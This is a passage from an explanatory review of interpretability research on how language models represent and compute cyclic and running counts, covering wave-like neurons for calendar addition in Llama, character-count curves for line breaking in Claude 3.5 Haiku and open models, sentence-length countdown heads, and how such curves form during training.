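In 17 of the 28 neurons, the two projections mainly read different inputs in the hour task. The researchers call these split neurons. In one neuron with period 5, the gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the up projection is active when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. If both were exact waves with w = 2π/5, their product would be

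cos(wa) cos(w(b − 1)) = ½ cos(w(a + b − 1)) + ½ cos(w(a − b + 1))

The first term is highest when the sum leaves a remainder of 1, as required. The second depends on the difference between the inputs, so other neurons have to cancel it. Squaring neurons in small networks produce the same kind of leftover term.

The other neurons are mixed, meaning both projections read both inputs. In ordinary addition all 28 neurons are mixed, perhaps because the model partly combines the two numbers before this MLP. That would also explain why distributed alignment search could not separate them.

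Split neurons resemble the clock algorithm, which multiplies a wave in one input by a wave in the other. But the researchers didn't show from Llama's weights how the unwanted terms cancel, although Yip and colleagues did this for a small transformer with constant attention. The plots for Llama show that the outputs add up to roughly the right angle, but other ways of combining the waves could also produce this result.

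Period 2 needs only two neurons, which write in opposite directions. One is active when an even number and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. When the researchers switched off just these two, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, as expected if period 2 helps tell neighbouring numbers apart. This pair alone couldn't distinguish decimal addition from addition on the cycle itself, since a 12-month or 24-hour cycle also has a wave of period 2. The neurons with periods 5 and 10, however, fit only decimal addition.

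These results also bear on whether Llama adds with waves or with a bag of heuristics. Each neuron on its own looks like a rule for remainders. But the neurons write their results into a few shared planes, and steering in those planes changes the answer. Separate rules would not need a shared intermediate result like this, and earlier evidence for one in Llama-3.1-8B was weak.

### How this fits the earlier experiments on circles

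Engels and colleagues intervened on the circular representations in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, but this left open whether the models rotate around the circle, look up the answer or convert the day to an ordinary number. Feucht and colleagues' results favour conversion to an ordinary number for Llama-3.1-8B.

The two sets of results concern different stages, since the earlier interventions changed the starting day in layers before the addition. The model can read the day from a circle of seven, add in base 10 and place the answer on a circle of seven again. The late circle in layers 22 to 25 also fits the results of Wurgaft and colleagues, who steered the answer smoothly around a weekday curve at layer 28.

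Feucht and colleagues caution that their mechanism may not extend beyond Llama-3.1-8B, even though other models have similar circles and decimal waves. These results therefore don't establish how Mistral 7B adds.

### The conversion back to a calendar word

How the model gets from 14 to February is still unexplained. It seems unlikely to use a general method for finding remainders, because it performs worse on direct questions such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?" than on the equivalent calendar questions. It could have learned which sums correspond to each month, but the researchers did not study this step.

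The step affects how far we can trust the model's answers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, cites the addition circuit as a "truly general and reliable algorithm" that supports trust in the model on new cases, as long as the circuit still controls the output. That description fits the addition circuit much better than the full procedure. The model gives the right month in only 55% of questions that go past December, and it often gets the month wrong after computing the correct sum.

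### Later tests of the 28 neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) repeated the test for ordinary addition in the same model. Switching off the 28 neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%, almost exactly as in the original test.

They also looked for the adder in three transcoders, which are networks that approximate an MLP with sparse features. One transcoder has 131,072 features, of which 87 wrote strongly to the original study's answer subspace. Removing the contributions of those 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%. Of the 87, 63 each closely matched one of the 28 neurons. Removing only those 63 left accuracy at 75.2%, while removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

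Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 features are artefacts of how transcoders learn. But removing the 24 together with the 63 did far more damage than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 may duplicate some of the information in the 63. The test supports the importance of the 28 neurons, but it is not a fully independent search for the adder because it started from the original neurons and subspace.

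Other work suggests that differently worded problems also share neurons outside calendar arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the neurons that matter most for arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. The overlap between the three sets was greatest when the researchers kept about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and it fell when they included more. This suggests that the formats share a small core of neurons, while other neurons depend more on the format, but the comparison does not include cyclic addition.

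The calendar experiments cover only forward addition. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions such as "What month is four months before July?" or "How many months are there from July to September?", which would require the model to subtract.

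## Running counts that do not wrap around

Weekdays repeat every seven steps, and the last digit of a number repeats every ten. Other quantities that a language model has to track don't wrap around. For example, the number of characters so far in a line rises until the line ends, and the number of words left in a sentence falls until the sentence ends. A slow wave can still mark a position in such a count, as long as the wave doesn't repeat within the count's range.

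*A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2* (Teplica, 2023), an early study of counts written in digits, examined how a six-layer language model continues sequences such as "147 148 149". The model was correct 99.8% of the time, and 86% of the time when only the MLP layers and six attention heads worked normally. Among the most important 0.5% of neurons, about a third responded mainly to the last digit, and another third varied slowly with the size of the number. Several neurons had periods of 2, 2.5, 5 or 100, which later studies also found in larger models that add. Most of these periods suit the last digit, so they don't explain how a model keeps a count that isn't written down.

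### Where to break a line

The number of characters in a line is a running count that does not wrap around. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies this count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts the next token has to predict the line breaks too. Its input doesn't include the token lengths or the line width.

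Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a text with lines of at most 50 characters. The last line has reached 42 characters and ends in "also called". The word "tin" would fit next, but "aluminum" needs ten characters, including its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line before it. The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

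### Why the curve ripples

For each character count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the layer 2 activations over all tokens with that count. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance between these averages. The averages lie in order of count along a twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three components.

Neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to stand out from noise, so on a straight line that starts at zero, the 150th count would be 150 times as far out as the first. A curve can keep all the counts at a similar distance from the centre, so the model may not use a straight line even though a linear probe could read the count with an R² of 0.985.

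Two interventions show that the model uses this six-dimensional space. Removing it raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. When the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line.

Ideally, each count would be similar to its neighbours and unrelated to all the others. This is easy in 150 dimensions but impossible in six. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the problem with points on a circle, which has no ends. The table of similarities is then circulant, like the table of scores for weekdays, so its eigenvectors are waves. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps the constant and the waves at frequencies 1 and 2, and drops the faster waves.

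If the five eigenvalues are equal, the similarity between two of 150 points that lie d steps apart is

(1 + 2 cos(wd) + 2 cos(2wd)) / 5

where w = 2π/150.

| Steps apart | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.00 |
| 45 | −0.25 |
| 60 | 0.00 |
| 75 | 0.20 |

The similarity drops below zero and then rises again. The researchers found this pattern, which they call ringing, in Haiku's vectors for character counts. The ripples in the curve have the same cause. The faster turn at frequency 2 makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart, as extra frequencies do in modular addition.

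Haiku's curve is close to a sum of such waves. Waves explained at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which are the directions that explain the most variance. The mismatch is at least partly due to uneven spacing. The researchers found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, with wider ranges at higher counts. In an exact Fourier representation, every extra character would rotate the representation by the same amount.

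Ringing alone is weak evidence for a Fourier representation. The researchers simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the rest, and these points also formed a rippled curve with ringing. A rotation slides a Fourier curve along itself, but in general no linear map does this for a rippled curve like the simulated one. Haiku's curve allows a movement similar to the rotation.

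### Comparing the count with the line width

At each line break, Haiku uses a second curve to represent the width of the line that just ended. Attention heads compare the two curves. A head turns the current token's vector into a query and each earlier token's vector into a key, and attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query.

Suppose both curves were perfect circles, with the character count i at angle wi and the line width k at angle wk. If the head's weights turn the count by a further wε, the dot product is

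cos(w(i + ε)) cos(wk) + sin(w(i + ε)) sin(wk) = cos(w(i + ε − k))

The formula's value is highest when the line has exactly ε characters left. The formula is the scoring step of Fourier multiplication, with ε in place of the second number and the line width in place of the candidate answer.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku, which they call boundary heads, that do much the same with the rippled curves. In these heads, a single rotation lines up the vector for each count with the vector for a slightly larger width, so the head attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the line width. If the vectors lay on straight lines instead of curves, the dot product would just multiply the two numbers and would not peak at the right distance.

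This comparison is the closest match to a Fourier circuit in the study, although the head's weights fix the size of the turn, while in modular addition the second number determines it. A single boundary head is also ambiguous, because one gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left. The model uses about three such heads in a layer, each with a different turn. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but their sum traces a curve in two dimensions that separates all the distances in the relevant range. Ablating those two dimensions again raised the loss mainly before line breaks.

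The model still has to check whether the next word fits. Near the end of the network, it represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary scored 0.91 at predicting line breaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### How attention heads build the count

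The researchers found that several attention heads in Haiku each make a rough estimate of the count, and the model adds their outputs. If Haiku instead built its count by rotation, a five-character token would turn the current position by five steps.

For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to the previous line break, and later it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so a head that attends to the line break for four tokens writes an estimate of about 16 characters during that time. If it then spreads its attention over eight tokens, it writes about 48 characters once the line break is out of its range. It also corrects the estimate when the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

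Each first-layer head's output changes over a different part of the line of text, moving along a roughly straight path. Because the outputs change at different points and in different directions, their sum follows a curve. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding six second-layer heads, which refine the first estimate, raises the R² to 0.97.

The researchers used this account to find text that disrupts the count. Some of the heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly code symbols. Insertions that drew more of the counting heads' attention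 away from the line break tended to affect the prediction more, as expected from this account.

### One turn in the open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's activations, but they can look for the curve in models with public weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) did this with text wrapped at 150 characters. For each model, the researchers took the layer where a linear probe predicted the count most accurately and measured how the average activations turn in the plane of the first two principal components.

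| Model | Probe R² | Variance in three components | Steps that turn the same way | Fitted period, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 97.1% | 99.2% | 154.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 95.3% | 97.7% | 154.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.87 | 93.9% | 80.0% | 155.1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 78.8% | 57.7% | 177.1 |

A period of 155 means the curve makes slightly less than one full turn over a whole line. The count never gets far enough to repeat, so this isn't counting modulo 155. The period may reflect the range of counts in the test. Measuring the same models on lines of other widths would show whether the period changes with the range.

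In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses its slow helix for character counts to predict line breaks. Removing the three main components at layer 5 sharply increased the distance between predicted and correct line breaks, while removing three random directions had little or no effect. The same model has decimal waves for sums of months, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Fine-tuning it on month questions made these waves cleaner and left most others almost unchanged.

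The helix only partly explains where the model breaks lines. The original model missed the correct position by 13.5 characters on average. When Todd and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights only to bring the activations closer to an ideal helix, the error fell to 7.3. Ordinary training on line breaks lowered it to 4.6. But copying the helix from either trained model into the original lowered the error only to 12.9, so most of the improvement depended on changes outside the helix's three dimensions.

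### Counting down to the end of a sentence

A model may also need to track how much it has left to write. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". When the requested length was below 11 words, almost all the sentences matched it exactly. At 24 words, the median error was still less than four words.

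To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers paired prompts that differed only in that length. They copied activations from the prompt with the shorter target into the one with the longer target, and tested whether the final word became more likely at the earlier position. Copying the activations at the token "-word" worked from about layer 4 to layer 18. The effect almost disappeared after that, so the model must have passed the length to later tokens by then.

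Only three attention heads in layer 18 carried a noticeable amount of information from that token to the sentence. Head 28's output is largest early in the sentence, head 24's in the middle and head 30's at the end. Their combined output rises smoothly and peaks just before the target length, whatever that length is. Dunefsky and colleagues identified the heads by the size of their outputs and don't report switching them off, so the causal evidence is stronger for the stored length than for these three heads.

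The target can also be implicit. The researchers wrote prompts with two random strings of equal length, such as base64 (a way of writing data as text), followed by a third. They took prompts whose first two strings had 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the activations at those strings' closing marks with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, nearly as accurately as when the prompt contained the shorter strings.

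The three heads read similar keys across these tasks. When the researchers matched each length in one kind of prompt to the length with the most similar key in another, the matched lengths followed a straight line, with an r² between 0.93 and 0.97. A length in words therefore has a key similar to that of a proportional length in characters.

The researchers then compared the heads' keys for the target length with their queries for the current position, using base64 strings of 5 to 49 characters. The keys and queries both lie on curves. In heads 24 and 30, the query for each position is most similar to the key for the target of the same length. In head 28, it is most similar to the key for a somewhat longer target, a shift like the one in Haiku's boundary heads. The similarities also show ringing.

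Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that the two models have the same geometric design. But they report no Fourier analysis or fitted period, and the simulation with points on a sphere shows that ringing can occur without a Fourier representation. Their results support the claim that both models compare two curves in the same way, though they don't show that the countdown uses periodic features.

To look for other uses of the countdown, the researchers built probes from the layer 18 attention output near the end of a sentence and ran them on 10,000 samples of varied text and 5,000 chat conversations. The probes responded strongly near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and table cells, and in haikus. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so the examples show how varied the uses may be but not how common they are. The researchers also did not intervene on these texts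 to check whether the heads determine where each sequence ends.

A linear probe can also estimate how many tokens remain in a whole answer. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), a probe on Qwen3-32B had an average error of 32.8 tokens on answers to maths problems, compared with 85.8 for always guessing the median. As the model writes, the estimate changes in ways that a simple countdown from an initial guess would not. A probe can't show whether the model uses this estimate to decide when to stop.

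### How the counting curve forms

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, 2026) tracks how a counting curve forms in a small transformer trained on synthetic text. All the lines had the same width, so the model, unlike Haiku, didn't have to infer the width from earlier lines. The curve emerged in a phase change, a rapid transition during training, just as the model began to predict line breaks accurately.

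The model came to depend on the curve gradually. Early in training, removing the subspace for the character count had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, removing the subspace raised the loss more and more and made the model less likely to predict line breaks. In modular addition, the damage from removing the key frequencies also grew over thousands of epochs, but it began long before accuracy on unseen sums rose.

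Chaudhari describes the transition as an escape from a saddle, a point where the loss is flat but curves downwards in at least one direction. During the transition, the loss briefly curved downwards in this way, and the updates to the attention weights lay in only a few directions. Smaller starting weights made the transition slower. The transition resembles the sudden drops in loss that Kunin and colleagues describe for two-layer networks with very small starting weights.
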